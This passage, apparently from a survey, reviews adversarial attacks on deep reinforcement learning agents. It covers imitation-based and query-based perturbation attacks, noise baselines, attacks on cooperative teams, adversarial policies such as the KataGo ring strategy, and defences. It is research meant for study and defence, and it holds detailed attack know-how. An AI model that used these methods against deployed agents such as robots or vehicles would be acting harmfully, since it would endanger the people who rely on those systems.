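Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used transfer to attack a Pong agent that was still learning. Their attacker trains a replica alongside the victim and uses it to perturb the victim's frames, so that the victim learns a policy the attacker chose. They confirmed that perturbations transfer between different networks of the victim's type. The game supplied eight frames a second, so the attacker had at most 125 ms to compute and insert each perturbation. But the victim's parameters changed throughout the attack, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well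 a fully trained agent would resist perturbations.

### Copying the victim by watching it

An attacker can often get a closer substitute by imitating the victim than by training a new agent. In imitation learning, a network learns to choose the same actions as another agent in the same situations.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, measured how much recorded play this takes in CartPole. They copied agents trained with the algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO2, computed a perturbation on the copy at each step, and checked whether it changed the original agent's action. The table shows how many times the action changed per 500-step episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

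| Recorded steps | DQN | A2C | PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 74.7 |
| 2,500 | 78.2 | 151.5 | 113.0 |
| 5,000 | 175.1 | 156.4 | 173.9 |

The attacker changed about a third of the victim's actions after observing only five thousand steps, or ten full episodes. However, the attacker also saw the victim's rewards and could train the copy further in the same game. Behzadan and Hsu counted changed actions rather than lost reward, so this test doesn't show how much damage the perturbations did. An agent is also much easier to copy in CartPole, which has four inputs, than in a game with images.

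*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tested imitation on harder tasks. The victim agents played Pong and the racing game Enduro, drove a car in the simulator TORCS, and controlled two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The attacker could change each value in an observation by at most 0.005 or 0.01, or by at most 0.05 or 0.1 in TORCS. In the games and the driving simulator, the attacker used score-based access to query the victim for the value it assigned to every possible action, and trained a copy to match those values.

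On TORCS, perturbations computed on the copy lowered the victim's reward more than perturbations from an independently trained agent, whether or not the copy had the victim's architecture. Xiao and colleagues plot the rewards without listing the values, so readers can rank the attacks but can't tell exactly how much each one lowered the reward.

### Querying the victim about each frame

Xiao and colleagues also used finite differences, the method that ZOO applies to classifiers. To save queries, their attacker first measures the slope at some randomly chosen pixels. Wherever the slope exceeds a threshold θ, the attacker also measures the neighbouring pixels, and it repeats this for several rounds. The search beats random sampling if pixels next to important ones are more likely than average to be important.

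They also proved a limit on the total error of the estimated gradient:

total error ≤ S · C · h² + (d − S) · θ

Here d is the number of pixels, S is the number with a slope of at least θ, h is the size of the test change, and C depends on how quickly the slopes vary. The first term is the error at the pixels the attacker measured, and the second is the error at those the attacker ignored. The second term can be large, since an Atari-sized frame may have thousands of ignored pixels. The proof also assumes that the search found every important pixel, which it may not have.

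The table shows the average number of queries per frame in TORCS with a limit of 0.05. The times assume 5 ms per query, as in the example above.

| Method | Queries per frame | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 14,112 | 71 s |
| 100 rounds | 5,926 | 30 s |
| 40 rounds | 3,513 | 18 s |
| 20 rounds | 2,042 | 10 s |
| 10 rounds | 1,233 | 6 s |

The searches that measured fewer pixels did about as much damage as measuring every pixel. With ten rounds, the attacker measured about 9% of the pixels. But even a 6-second search takes 120 times as long as one step of a 20 Hz controller, and Xiao and colleagues class all of these attacks as too slow for real time.

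Another version of the attack reuses one perturbation for many frames. The attacker estimates gradients on some of an episode's first k frames, averages them, and adds the resulting perturbation to every later frame. In TORCS, this did nearly as much damage as the same attack with the victim's real gradients. The right k differed between tasks, with k = 10 enough for Pong, while in Enduro 160 worked better than 10 or 60. An attacker would have to know a suitable k in advance or find it by trial and error.

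With k = 60, Xiao and colleagues' more selective version uses only a fifth of the frames, or 12. At 1,233 queries per frame, it needs about 14,800 queries, compared with 1.2 million for attacking every frame of a 1,000-step episode. At 5 ms per query, those 14,800 queries would still take 74 seconds, which is longer than the 50-second episode.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless class this attack as fast enough, presumably because adding a finished perturbation takes almost no time. Tekgul and Marchal object that the attacker has to freeze the task while computing the perturbation. They instead computed it from a recording of an earlier episode. Adding it to a frame took about 0.027 ms, while an Atari game running at 60 Hz allows 16.7 ms per frame. With a perturbation limit of 0.01, they reduced agents' returns by up to 100% in Breakout, Freeway and Pong.

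Tekgul and Marchal used the victim's gradients, and they say that black-box attacks can't run in real time because they need too many queries. This is true of attacks that query the victim at every frame, but an attacker could make the queries between episodes and reuse the perturbation. The TORCS results suggest that estimated gradients can be good enough for this, at least with limits of 0.05 or more.

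A deployed agent will usually reveal only its actions. In a game with a few buttons, the agent is like a classifier that returns only a label, so an attacker would need a decision-based attack and probably more queries. A robot's action is often a list of numbers, such as the force at each joint, which can change gradually as the observation changes. An attacker could measure these rates of change directly, but would still have to work out which changes in force do harm.

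### Why random noise is the necessary baseline

Random noise does little to most classifiers, but it can do much more harm to agents because they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a single mistake loses a game of 1,000 steps, and noise causes a mistake at 1% of steps. The agent then has only a 0.004% chance of getting through the game. An attack that causes mistakes at 5% of steps changes five times as many actions, but it can hardly make the agent lose more games, since the agent already loses almost all of them.

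Evaluations need to compare the damage from an attack with the damage from random noise of the same size, which requires no queries, substitute model or training. If an agent scores 20 normally, 8 with noise and 7 under attack, the attack lowers the score by 13 points, but noise alone lowers it by 12. Only the remaining point comes from what the attacker learned about the victim.

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for CartPole, Pong and Space Invaders. Their attacker couldn't query the victim or train in the game, so they recorded 500 episodes of play and trained a network to predict the victim's next action or next ten actions. The predictions were 82% to 97% accurate. They then used this network to compute perturbations and added them to the victim's observations.

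In CartPole, these perturbations changed the victim's action more often than Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm. Yet in all three games they lowered the score only slightly more than noise did, if at all. The size needed to make the agent fail depended much more on the game than on the method. An L2 norm of 0.8 was enough in Pong, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over a frame, these norms correspond to changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel.

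The attacks also became less effective as an episode went on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the perturbed agent reached situations missing from the recordings, where the predictor no longer matched its behavior. The attacker's errors therefore build up as well. An attacker who has only watched good play also can't tell which of the agent's unused actions would do the most harm.

Zhao and colleagues say that earlier attacks also beat noise only marginally. This criticism seems too broad for attackers with full access. Yu and Sun's Pong agent lost every point to a perturbation of 0.003 per pixel, about a third the size that Zhao and colleagues needed, although the agents were different. The criticism is more convincing for transferred perturbations, where the attacker has much less information. Yu and Sun didn't include plain noise in their comparison. Noise of 0.0005 seems unlikely to reduce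 a Breakout agent's score by two thirds, but it could explain more of the Chopper Command losses.

Xiao and colleagues tested noise in TORCS and found it ineffective. However, they drew one noise pattern and reused it at every step for the rest of the episode. They also drew the noise uniformly from the allowed range, which gives it on average only 58% of the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. A fair test would compare perturbations of the same size and also try fresh noise at each step.

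Perturbations may be more useful when the attacker wants a mistake at a particular moment. Zhao and colleagues perturbed a single frame to change what the agent did several steps later. With changes of more than 0.7 per pixel, enough to turn a dark pixel nearly white, the attack succeeded over 70% of the time in every case. But any disturbance that sends the agent along a different path can change its later actions, so this attack should also be compared with a noise baseline.

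### Attacks on cooperative teams

Agents that work together need to agree about what is going on around them. If two robots have to catch the same object, an attacker can stop them by making each one see it in a different place.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built two attacks on this idea, Misalign and Hadamard. Neither requires the attacker to query the agents or see their actions, rewards or training environment. The attacker can change the agents' observations in both attacks but can read them only in Misalign.

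For Misalign, the attacker records observations and trains a network f to predict what each agent sees from what its teammates see. The prediction error for a team of n agents is

error = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

where oᵢ is agent i's observation and o₋ᵢ stands for the observations of all the others. During the attack, the attacker takes ten gradient steps on f to find small changes that make this error as large as possible.

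Suppose two agents both see a target at position (3, 4), so f predicts that each sees what the other sees. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.2. Moving the target to (3.2, 4.2) for one agent and (2.8, 3.8) for the other makes them disagree by 0.4 on both coordinates, and the error rises from 0 to 0.32. If the attacker picked the directions at random, some changes would match and the average error would be 0.16.

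The Hadamard attack uses orthogonal patterns of +ε and −ε, such as (+, +) for one agent and (+, −) for the other, so any two patterns differ in exactly half of their entries. In the example, the error is always 0.16, while with random signs it is 0.16 only on average.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks in which agents collect food on a grid (Level-Based Foraging), fetch shelves (Multi-Robot Warehouse) or fight as a team (StarCraft). By default, the attacker trained f on observations from 5,000 environment steps. As few as 1,000 steps could be enough, and using up to 100,000 did not consistently improve the results.

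The researchers compared the attacks with five kinds of random noise and reported the most damaging one at each budget, which makes the baseline harder to beat than a single type of noise. One of the five changes every number by the full ε, which also removes the difference in size that complicates the TORCS comparison. The imitation attacker received 5,000 steps of observations and actions.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Compared with noise | Compared with imitation |
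|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 10 | Hadamard consistently did more damage | At least one of the two attacks matched or beat it in 6 tasks |
| Multi-Robot Warehouse | 6 | Hadamard consistently did more damage | The attacks came close in all but one task |
| StarCraft | 6 | Hadamard was hardly better in 3 tasks | Misalign did more damage at many budgets in 5 tasks |

Misalign came close to a white-box attack in two of the StarCraft tasks. But that white-box attack only makes each agent's preferred action less likely and isn't designed to reduce the team's return directly, so a better attack with the same access might do much more harm.

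Hadamard's mixed results are partly expected, because random sign patterns in long observations are already almost at right angles to each other, so carefully chosen patterns should add little. Hadamard did well in the foraging tasks, where observations have only 15 to 18 numbers, and its advantage often disappeared in StarCraft, where they have 82 to 285. But it also beat noise in the warehouse tasks, where observations have 71 to 351 numbers, so length can't be the whole explanation.

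Some attacks slowed a team down without stopping it. In one foraging task where all the agents had to act together, Misalign with a budget of 0.2 made episodes 139% longer. The effect was weak in other tasks, and episodes became shorter at some small budgets.

Misalign remained strong when the attacker changed the observations of only half the team. The attacker can also use f to choose targets, by picking the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others'. Choosing Hadamard's targets this way instead of at random reduced the return by a further 11.5% of its original value in foraging, and by about 6% in the other two benchmarks. The attacker still has to read every agent's observations to do this, which may be harder in a real system than recording the actions of one agent in plain view.

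## How well do adversarial policies work on their own?

The damage that an adversarial policy does unaided is the baseline that any combined attack has to beat.

### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues derived the one-player problem by treating the fixed victim as part of the adversary's environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b. Averaging over the actions that the victim's policy π_v might choose gives the transition function that the adversary faces:

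T_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_v(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The left side depends only on the state and the adversary's own action, as in an ordinary one-player problem. The adversary's reward can be rewritten in the same way. An attacker who doesn't know π_v can't calculate T_α, even if they know the game's rules perfectly. But reinforcement learning needs only samples from T_α, and every step of play provides one.

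Suppose the victim takes penalty kicks and aims left 70% of the time. A goalkeeper who always dives left, and saves every shot on that side, stops 70% of them. Suppose also that the victim aims left 95% of the time when the goalkeeper has an arm raised. The arm's position is part of s, so raising it changes π_v(b | s) and therefore T_α. A goalkeeper who raises an arm and then dives left stops 95% of shots. Exploiting odd reactions in the victim earns the adversary more reward, so the attacker doesn't have to tell it to look for them.

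The reduction needs a fixed victim. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. The problem is harder if the victim remembers earlier steps, because s then has to include the contents of its memory, which the adversary can't see. Ten of the eleven victims in their experiments had this kind of memory.

A perfect solution to the one-player problem would be the best possible response to the victim, and would show exactly how exploitable the victim is. Training usually finds a weaker policy, so the victim may still be exploitable even if the trained adversary rarely wins. A high win rate does prove that the victim has a weakness.

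### The humanoid robot experiments

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of each other. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

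The attackers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training lasted 20 million timesteps and took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps, so the adversary used 1.5% to 2.9% as many. These figures exclude the computation used to tune the attack, which included a random search over 100 settings. The researchers kept the best of five adversaries for each victim.

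In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker won 47% of episodes against the runner, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversaries also did better than normal opponents against most victims in Kick and Defend.

Sumo Humans was harder to attack. A player that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best normal opponents. The researchers had also changed a rule in the attacker's favour. A robot that fell before its opponent touched it now lost, but the victims had trained under Bansal's rules, where such a fall was a tie.

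The adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers they observe. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of those numbers in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so comparing these two games can't show whether the explanation is right. Sumo Ants is a better test of ways to strengthen an adversarial policy than You Shall Not Pass, where the unaided adversary already wins 86% of episodes.

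### Why do the victims lose?

A blocker could stop the runner by getting in its way or by making it react badly to what it observes. To separate the two, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner, replacing the blocker's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They didn't retrain the adversarial blocker. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Normal runner | Blinded runner |
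|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner made it much worse against a normal blocker and almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary moved the same way in both cases, so it must have been winning through the runner's observations. Blinding is still not a good defence, because a normal blocker beats the blinded runner most of the time and a new adversary might learn to obstruct it physically.

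Gleave and colleagues tested whether victims lose simply because an opponent is unfamiliar, using one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move its joints. Both won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't defeat the runner. The same result in Sumo Humans is weaker evidence, because a robot that doesn't balance itself soon falls and loses whatever the victim does. In Kick and Defend these opponents won up to 30% to 50% of episodes, so some of an adversary's wins there may come from kickers that often miss anyway.

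The researchers also recorded the activations inside the victims' networks, fitted a statistical model to those produced by a normal opponent, and measured how likely the others were under that model. The activations produced by the adversary were the least likely. But those produced by the random opponent were only slightly more likely, and the runner almost always beat that opponent. Unusual activations may therefore be part of how the attack works, but they aren't enough to explain it.

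### Fine-tuning against a known adversary

The obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary that beats it. For the runner in You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against normal blockers. Including normal blockers in the training gave about the same protection with a smaller loss of skill, as the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

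Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground to trip the runner. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the runner harder to confuse, but the attacker needed only another training run to win again.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

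The robots weren't especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

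KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, the program uses this network to explore future positions, adding them one at a time to a tree. The number of positions it explores is its number of visits. At each of its own turns in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + N(c))

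Here V(c) is the average estimated result after move c, p(c) is the probability the network gives c, N is the number of positions explored from the current one onwards, and N(c) is the number explored after c. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried moves with a high p(c).

An ordinary search assumes that the opponent also looks for its best move. Whenever it is the victim's turn in the search tree, Wang and colleagues' adversary instead runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move from the probabilities it returns. The adversary can therefore plan around mistakes that a good player wouldn't make.

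The Go attack needs more access than the robot attack, whose adversary saw only the victim's actions during play. The Go attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the probabilities, but not the network's weights or gradients. For a classifier, this would be called score-based access. The adversary also queries positions that never come up in the game, so the attack already combines a learned opponent with one feature of a query attack.

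Modeling the victim accurately can greatly increase an adversary's win rate. The standard version of the adversary's search ignores the victim's own search, while a version that uses more compute simulates all of it. Against KataGo playing with 8 visits, one adversary won 15% of games with the standard version and 88% with the full simulation. The strongest adversary was already winning nearly every game, and the full simulation made no difference to its results at up to 128 victim visits.

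### From passing too early to losing a ring of stones

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, at about the level of a weak professional. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. A game ends when both players pass, and the rules used award no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are certain to be captured. Human players would agree to remove them before scoring, but KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and the researchers had set it to play by them.

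The researchers stopped this attack by prohibiting KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Later in training, they also increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move.

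This adversary exploits a different weakness by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, as an amateur would. Instead, for most of the game, it typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The table shows how often this adversary beat the unrepaired KataGo, using 600 visits per move itself.

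| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still wins 72% of games. That figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but more search clearly made KataGo harder to beat without removing the vulnerability.

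Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU days, or six years on a single V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, while a later estimate is 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for only 1,206 GPU days, won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits. Each robot adversary, by contrast, took eight hours to train.

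The adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. It must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, because a program that was simply better at Go would beat the amateurs too. Wang and colleagues describe a separate study in which Timbers and colleagues used a similar method to win 65% of games against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero playing with 800 visits. That copy may have been only as strong as a good professional.

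### Can people copy the strategy?

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring strategy without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

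The trained adversary transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents, so it planned for KataGo's moves instead of theirs. The expert could adapt the idea to a new opponent, which may matter more in a real attack than an algorithm's transfer rate. An attacker could learn a strategy from a downloadable program and then use it against another program, even if playing that program is their only access to it.

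Attackers could also try to perturb the Go board. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Lan and colleagues that adds two moves to the position KataGo is given. KataGo then plays badly if it uses fewer than 50 visits. But an attacker who can force moves on KataGo could make it resign. In Go, adding perturbations to an adversarial policy would therefore make the attack trivial unless the attacker's control were very limited.

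### Three attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

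Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training the victim against each new adversary and then the adversary against the improved victim. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional design.

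The table shows how well the adversaries trained against each victim performed. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a percentage of its victim's.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
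| Same network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

None of the defences stopped the attack, and every adversary in the table used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, with 6% of the victim's compute, but did worse when the victim searched more.

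The defences made attacks harder. The networks trained on ring positions lost 27% and 56% of games with 65,536 visits. The original KataGo lost 82% even with a million visits, so it would probably have lost at least that many with 65,536.

The nine-round defence may be better than it looks in the table. The adversary that won 42% of games had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, which a real attacker couldn't do. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against only the final version. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stopped. Its training took 1,401 GPU days, about a fifth of what the nine rounds took. However, the defence made the program weaker in normal play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66% of games.

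The vision transformer result shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, since even the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program without further training. The result is weak evidence that the attack takes little compute, because the adversary trained for 2,632 GPU days in total, mostly in earlier attacks on KataGo, while the transformer trained for only 563. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

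A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks, and amateurs could defend against all of them. The programs learned to resist the specific rings they trained on, but not rings in general. Defending against a known attack took far less computing power than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to train adversaries as to train the victim.

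*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a more recent method that, instead of training an opponent, searches for game situations in which a fixed agent plays badly. Like random search against a classifier, it uses neither gradients nor training. But the attacker must be able to place the agent in those situations, whereas an adversarial policy reaches them through legal play.

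### Opponents that aren't opponents

Go and the robot games are close to zero-sum, but in cooperative tasks a partner can do plenty of harm just by refusing to help, which reveals little about the victim. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), the adversary still tries to minimise the victim's return, but its policy must also be a best response to some other policy, which rules out pointless sabotage.

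Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used bystanders instead of opponents as adversaries. The bystanders, such as other cars on a motorway or neutral soldiers near a battle, share the environment but take no part in the victims' task. The attacker can't see the victims' networks, actions or rewards. During each episode it sees only what the bystanders observe, and at the end it learns how the victims did.

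With no contest to win, the bystanders need another source of reward. Peng and colleagues reward them for things that lead to failure, such as damage to the victims or delays. Because the attacker can't measure these at every step, a second network M estimates each step's reward from the bystanders' observations oₜ. It trains to make the estimates add up to the episode's known total R, by minimising

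(R − Σₜ M(oₜ))²

If the victims fail in an episode worth 10 to the bystanders, and the network's estimates for three steps are 1, 2 and 4, the estimates sum to 7 and the error is (10 − 7)² = 9. Over many episodes, the network can learn which situations tend to come before a failure and give the bystanders feedback long before the episode ends.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator.

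| Victims' task | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These effects are large, but the experiments don't show how the bystanders cause them. Peng and colleagues didn't blind the victims to the bystanders, the way Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent. The three hostile cars that surround a single victim at the intersection may simply be blocking the road. Peng and colleagues also didn't compare the trained bystanders with ones that follow a simple obstructive rule, so it's unclear how much of the damage required learning.

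The attack also takes a lot of training. On the map with eight marines a side, two bystanders took about 2 million episodes to train, compared with 18 million under a more conventional reward. An attacker could not stage 2 million traffic incidents on real roads, so they would need a copy of the victim and a good simulator.

Retraining the victims had much the same drawback as retraining the runner. On one StarCraft map, it raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tried PATROL, a defence that Guo and colleagues designed for two-player zero-sum games. With one marine on each side, the defended victim won 98% of games without an attack and 82% against the bystander attack. After Peng and colleagues changed the number of bystanders and retrained them, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38%.

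## Does a learned policy make perturbation attacks stronger?

An attacker who perturbs an agent's observations has to choose a harmful action for the victim, then find an input that leads the victim to take it. Finding the input is much like attacking a classifier. Choosing the action is harder, because the harm may come many steps later. The attacker can train a policy to help with this choice, and in some attacks that policy also produces the perturbation.

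### Attacking only at critical moments

Mistakes in Pong do the most harm just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the victim's action probabilities to recognise such moments. At each step their attacker computes

c(s) = (probability of the most likely action) − (probability of the least likely action)

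and perturbs the observation only if c reaches a threshold β. Suppose β is 0.8. If the victim's three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, c is 0.88 and the attacker strikes. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is 0.03 and the attacker waits.

Lin and his co-authors perturbed frames with Carlini and Wagner's method, which needs the victim's gradients, and aimed for the victim's least likely action. On five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them, so the timing made the attack harder to notice but not more damaging.

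This rule isn't learned and depends only on the current step. The victim may assign a high probability to one action even where a mistake is easy to correct, and its least likely action isn't necessarily the most harmful one.

### Leading the victim to a chosen state

In the same paper's "enchanting attack", the attacker plans ahead to lead the victim to a target state. The attacker trains a network to predict future frames from the current one and a sequence of actions. At each step, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted endings are closest to the target, and samples again from sequences like those. After several rounds, the attacker perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence. The attacker then plans again from the resulting state, in case the perturbation failed. The prediction network needs no information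 about the victim, but the perturbation step uses the victim's gradients.

Lin and colleagues created target states by taking random actions from some point in a game and recording the resulting state. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the frame predictions less accurate. The test has no baseline for how often an unattacked victim would have come equally close to the target. The missing baseline matters most for nearby targets, because a game can't change much in a few steps.

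In 2020, Jieyu Lin and colleagues extended the approach to cooperative teams in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to choose a harmful action for one team member, then used gradients to find a perturbation that made that member take that action.

### A policy that produces the whole perturbation

The attacker can instead train a single policy that takes the true state and outputs the complete perturbation. Huan Zhang and colleagues described this problem in 2020 as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition. The process has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. It also has, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show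 the victim, such as every picture within the perturbation budget. The attacker's policy g picks an observation s̄ from B(s), so the victim acts according to

π_g(a | s) = Σ_s̄ g(s̄ | s) · π(a | s̄)

The environment still moves on from the true state s.

Because the victim's policy π is fixed, this is a one-player problem, as with adversarial policies. The attacker's actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the victim's loss. A perfect solution would be the most damaging attack within the budget. The attacker can look for it with ordinary reinforcement learning, without the victim's gradients.

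Qiaoben and colleagues use a small grid world to show why an attack that considers only the current step can miss this solution. The routes to the best and worst squares pass through a shared square, and both go right from there. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its preferred action makes it less likely to move right, and so less likely to reach the worst square. A better attacker would leave the victim alone at the shared square and attack later.

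Training the policy is hard when the observations are images, because the policy has to output as many numbers as the observation contains. An observation in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 numbers, while an Atari frame has more than 6,000. Reinforcement learning finds good actions by trying random variations, but random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so the policy has little to learn from.

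### Learning the worst behaviour first

Qiaoben and her co-authors avoided this problem by splitting the attack into two stages. They first trained a "deceptive" policy, π⁻, on the victim's task with the reward reversed, so it learned to do as badly as possible. This policy outputs game actions instead of pictures, and the attacker can train it without access to the victim. Training it on Atari took a million steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims.

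During the attack, they searched at each step for the perturbation that made the victim behave most like the deceptive policy:

δ = argmin D_KL(π(· | s + δ) ‖ π⁻(· | s)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the deceptive policy moves left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. A perturbation that changes the victim's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.15, while one that changes them to 0.3 and 0.7 gives 1.03, so the attacker prefers the first. The attacker uses the victim's gradients to search for the perturbation, in either one step or ten.

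The table gives average returns over 50 episodes on four simulated robot tasks. The MAD attack pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values. The learned policy here outputs the whole perturbation.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Learned policy | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
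| Walker2d | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

Both attacks that involve learning, the learned policy and the two-stage attack, did more damage than MAD, though the learned policy barely did so on Walker2d. Random noise accounts for at most a quarter of the two-stage attack's effect. The two-stage attack beat the learned policy, which its designers had called "optimal", on every task except HalfCheetah. A method that is optimal in theory can still lose if training doesn't find the optimum. But the two-stage attack used the victim's gradients, which the learned policy doesn't need, so some of its advantage may come from that extra access.

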